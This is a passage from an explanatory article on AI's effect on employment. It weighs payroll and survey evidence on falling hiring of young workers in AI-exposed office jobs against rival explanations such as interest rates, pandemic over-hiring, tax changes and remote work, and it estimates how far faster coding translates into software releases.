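| 50% | 74 | 0.74 points | 0.37 points |
| 100% | 148 | 1.48 points | 0.74 points |

A fall of 19% would be a serious problem for the people in that group, but it would be easy to miss in a national rate that moves by one or two tenths of a point for many other reasons.

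The same thing happens inside the Stanford payroll data. The two most exposed groups of jobs accounted for 57% of employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, so the 11% decline in those groups lowered the age group's employment by about six percentage points. Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of that, so the age group's employment fell by 1.9% overall. Workers of that age make up less than a tenth of the sample, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. The Yale and Stanford results are therefore compatible, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves find no widespread displacement.

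Breaking unemployment down by occupation only partly solves the problem, because the Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to their last job. A computer science graduate who has only worked in a café and cannot find a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker. Atkinson and Yamco found that the decline among exposed young workers came mainly from fewer people moving straight from outside the labour force into a job. Some of these people never appear in the statistics for the occupation they could not enter.

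### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the data. The Current Population Survey is too small to give reliable figures for groups as narrow as 23-year-old bookkeepers. ADP's records are much larger, but they over-represent big firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's records with the American Community Survey, a larger government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The table shows how much more slowly young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed.

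| Industries | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

Across all industries, the survey's gap is small enough to be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, where most people expect AI to matter first, the two sources nearly agree. They disagree most in schools, hospitals and government, and some of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey. It would be wrong to apply the 19% figure to the whole country, but the decline in office industries looks real.

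Researchers also measure exposure differently. Some rate what a language model could do in theory, and others count what people actually use it for. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines the two. The choice makes little difference in the Stanford data, where young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls by 10% to 13% under all five alternative measures. The results depend much more on whether researchers compare occupations, as at Stanford, or firms that do and do not promote AI, as in Denmark.

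Studies have disagreed about whether AI is linked to larger or smaller rises in unemployment. Fortune (2025) reported on a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that linked AI adoption in an occupation to rising unemployment. But in the same year, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI (Brookings, *Research on AI and the labor market*).

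**Interest rates and pandemic hiring.** The main rival explanation is that firms hired too many office workers during the pandemic and stopped hiring when borrowing became expensive. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. They argue that the later fall in employment was the delayed result of a hiring freeze, which would affect the youngest workers first whatever its cause.

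A cut in recruitment can shrink the youngest group of workers much more than older groups, even without layoffs. Suppose, as an idealised example, that everyone in an occupation starts at 22 and stays. Each year a quarter of the 22-to-25 group turns 26, and new recruits replace them. If firms cut recruitment by a fifth, the group is 5% smaller after one year, 10% after two and 20% after four. The group aged 41 to 49 barely shrinks, because most people who join it are 40-year-olds who already have jobs.

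A one-fifth cut in hiring starting in November 2022 would make the group about 18% smaller by June 2026, close to the measured gap. The gap can therefore keep widening for years after a single cut, so its steady growth is not by itself evidence that AI's effect is getting stronger. But the cut has to last for this to happen. If firms had resumed normal hiring when interest rates fell, the group would have begun to recover, and it did not. In this example the gap would stop growing towards the end of 2026, so further widening in 2027 would mean that firms had cut hiring again.

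Brynjolfsson and colleagues have two more replies. The first is that allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate, from 17.9 points to 17.8. However, they concede that their measure of sensitivity comes mostly from industries that make goods, so it may work badly for office jobs. The second reply, which is stronger, concerns the pandemic boom in exposed occupations. These had gained 13 points on the others by mid-2020 but lost that advantage by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting their earlier hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for roughly another 17 points.

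**Tax.** From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct all their research spending, including software development, from taxable income in the year they spent it. A software firm that spent all its revenue on developers could owe tax despite making no profit, which gave it a good reason to hire fewer developers. This could explain part of the fall in programming jobs but not the wider pattern, because the Stanford estimate hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations and falls only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

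**Remote work.** A firm whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people, since juniors are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explains the falling share of juniors among new recruits in exposed jobs. The Stanford team applied Lambert and Schindler's method to ADP's data and found that AI exposure still mattered. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking remote work to graduates' unemployment in 2026. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI can often help with the jobs that people can do from home.

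**Hiring has been weak generally.** By 2025 economists were describing a "low-hire, low-fire" market, with few layoffs and few openings (Fortune, *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*, 2025). This is hard on anyone who doesn't yet have a job. The rate at which unemployed people find work has fallen since mid-2023, and Borovičková and Macaluso calculate in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall. AI cannot easily explain that half. But the fall was larger in highly exposed occupations, and the researchers call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

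Most of these studies find that the change has come through hiring rather than layoffs. California may be an exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows claims for unemployment benefits there, and the Stanford paper describes its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

On this evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office occupations, though likely by less than 19%. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom better explain why the decline began than why it lasted so long. The Danish result is the main reason for doubt, and nobody has yet explained it convincingly.

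### More code, but not as many more products

Agents have increased output more in programming than in any other occupation, so programming is a good test of whether cheaper output leads to fewer workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to reverse did not rise.

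This firm used AI to get more work from its developers rather than to employ fewer of them. But a pull request is only a step towards a product, and a change can stay in the code without being useful to anyone.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

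A simple calculation shows what could produce such a gap. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else (deciding what to build, reviewing, testing, dealing with users) takes as long as before. The same team can then make about 1.3 times as many releases:

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

If AI made the coding instant, releases would rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. Agents would have to take over much of that work too before a firm could produce several times as much with the same staff.

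The effect on jobs depends on whether employers look at the amount of code or the number of releases. To keep up its old number of releases, a firm would need about 77 of every 100 developers, and if it wanted 30% more releases, it would need all 100. A manager who looked only at the 2.8-fold increase in code might conclude that 36 were enough. Writing code with less labor therefore leads to fewer programmers only if the rest of the job also takes less labor, or if firms do not want much more software. Demand for more software may be limited, since the downloads suggest that users wanted the extra releases less than the earlier ones.

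Releases are also an imperfect measure, because one might fix a spelling mistake and another might contain a year's work. Firms could therefore be getting more than 30% extra value from the code. The study's results also reflect the tools its developers had, and newer agents can do more of the testing and reviewing.

### What this means for 2027 to 2030

Most of these results concern AI much weaker than today's. The Danish surveys were done before any model's time horizon had reached an hour, and agents have since become much better at both METR's tests and the paid projects in the Remote Labor Index. A finding that chatbots did not change pay in 2024 is poor evidence about the effects of agents that can finish a freelancer's project.

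Danish employers adopted chatbots quickly and workers liked them, but hours and earnings stayed the same. Predictions of fast job displacement therefore assume that agents will affect jobs more than chatbots have. That is plausible because an agent can do a whole task without someone typing each request, but there are no good data yet on how agents affect employment.

Clear evidence of AI's effect on jobs may not appear for a while. The government records that link workers to their employers arrive four to six months late and do not include occupations, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). If firms began replacing experienced staff in December 2026, those records would not show it until spring 2027 at the earliest, although payroll data could show it sooner. Gimbel expects the next big test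 to be a recession, when firms have a stronger reason to adopt AI widely. A calm labour market in a growing economy does not show what employers would do if they had to cut costs.

If the current trend continued, it would not cause mass unemployment either. The Stanford gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months, and at that rate it would reach about 34% by the end of 2029. In the imaginary labour force of 10,000, this would add at most half a point to the unemployment rate. Even if every young worker in the most exposed occupations lost their job, the rate would rise by only 1.5 points. For unemployment to reach the 10% or more that Dario Amodei has warned of, many experienced workers would also have to lose their jobs, and their employment in exposed occupations was still growing as of June 2026.
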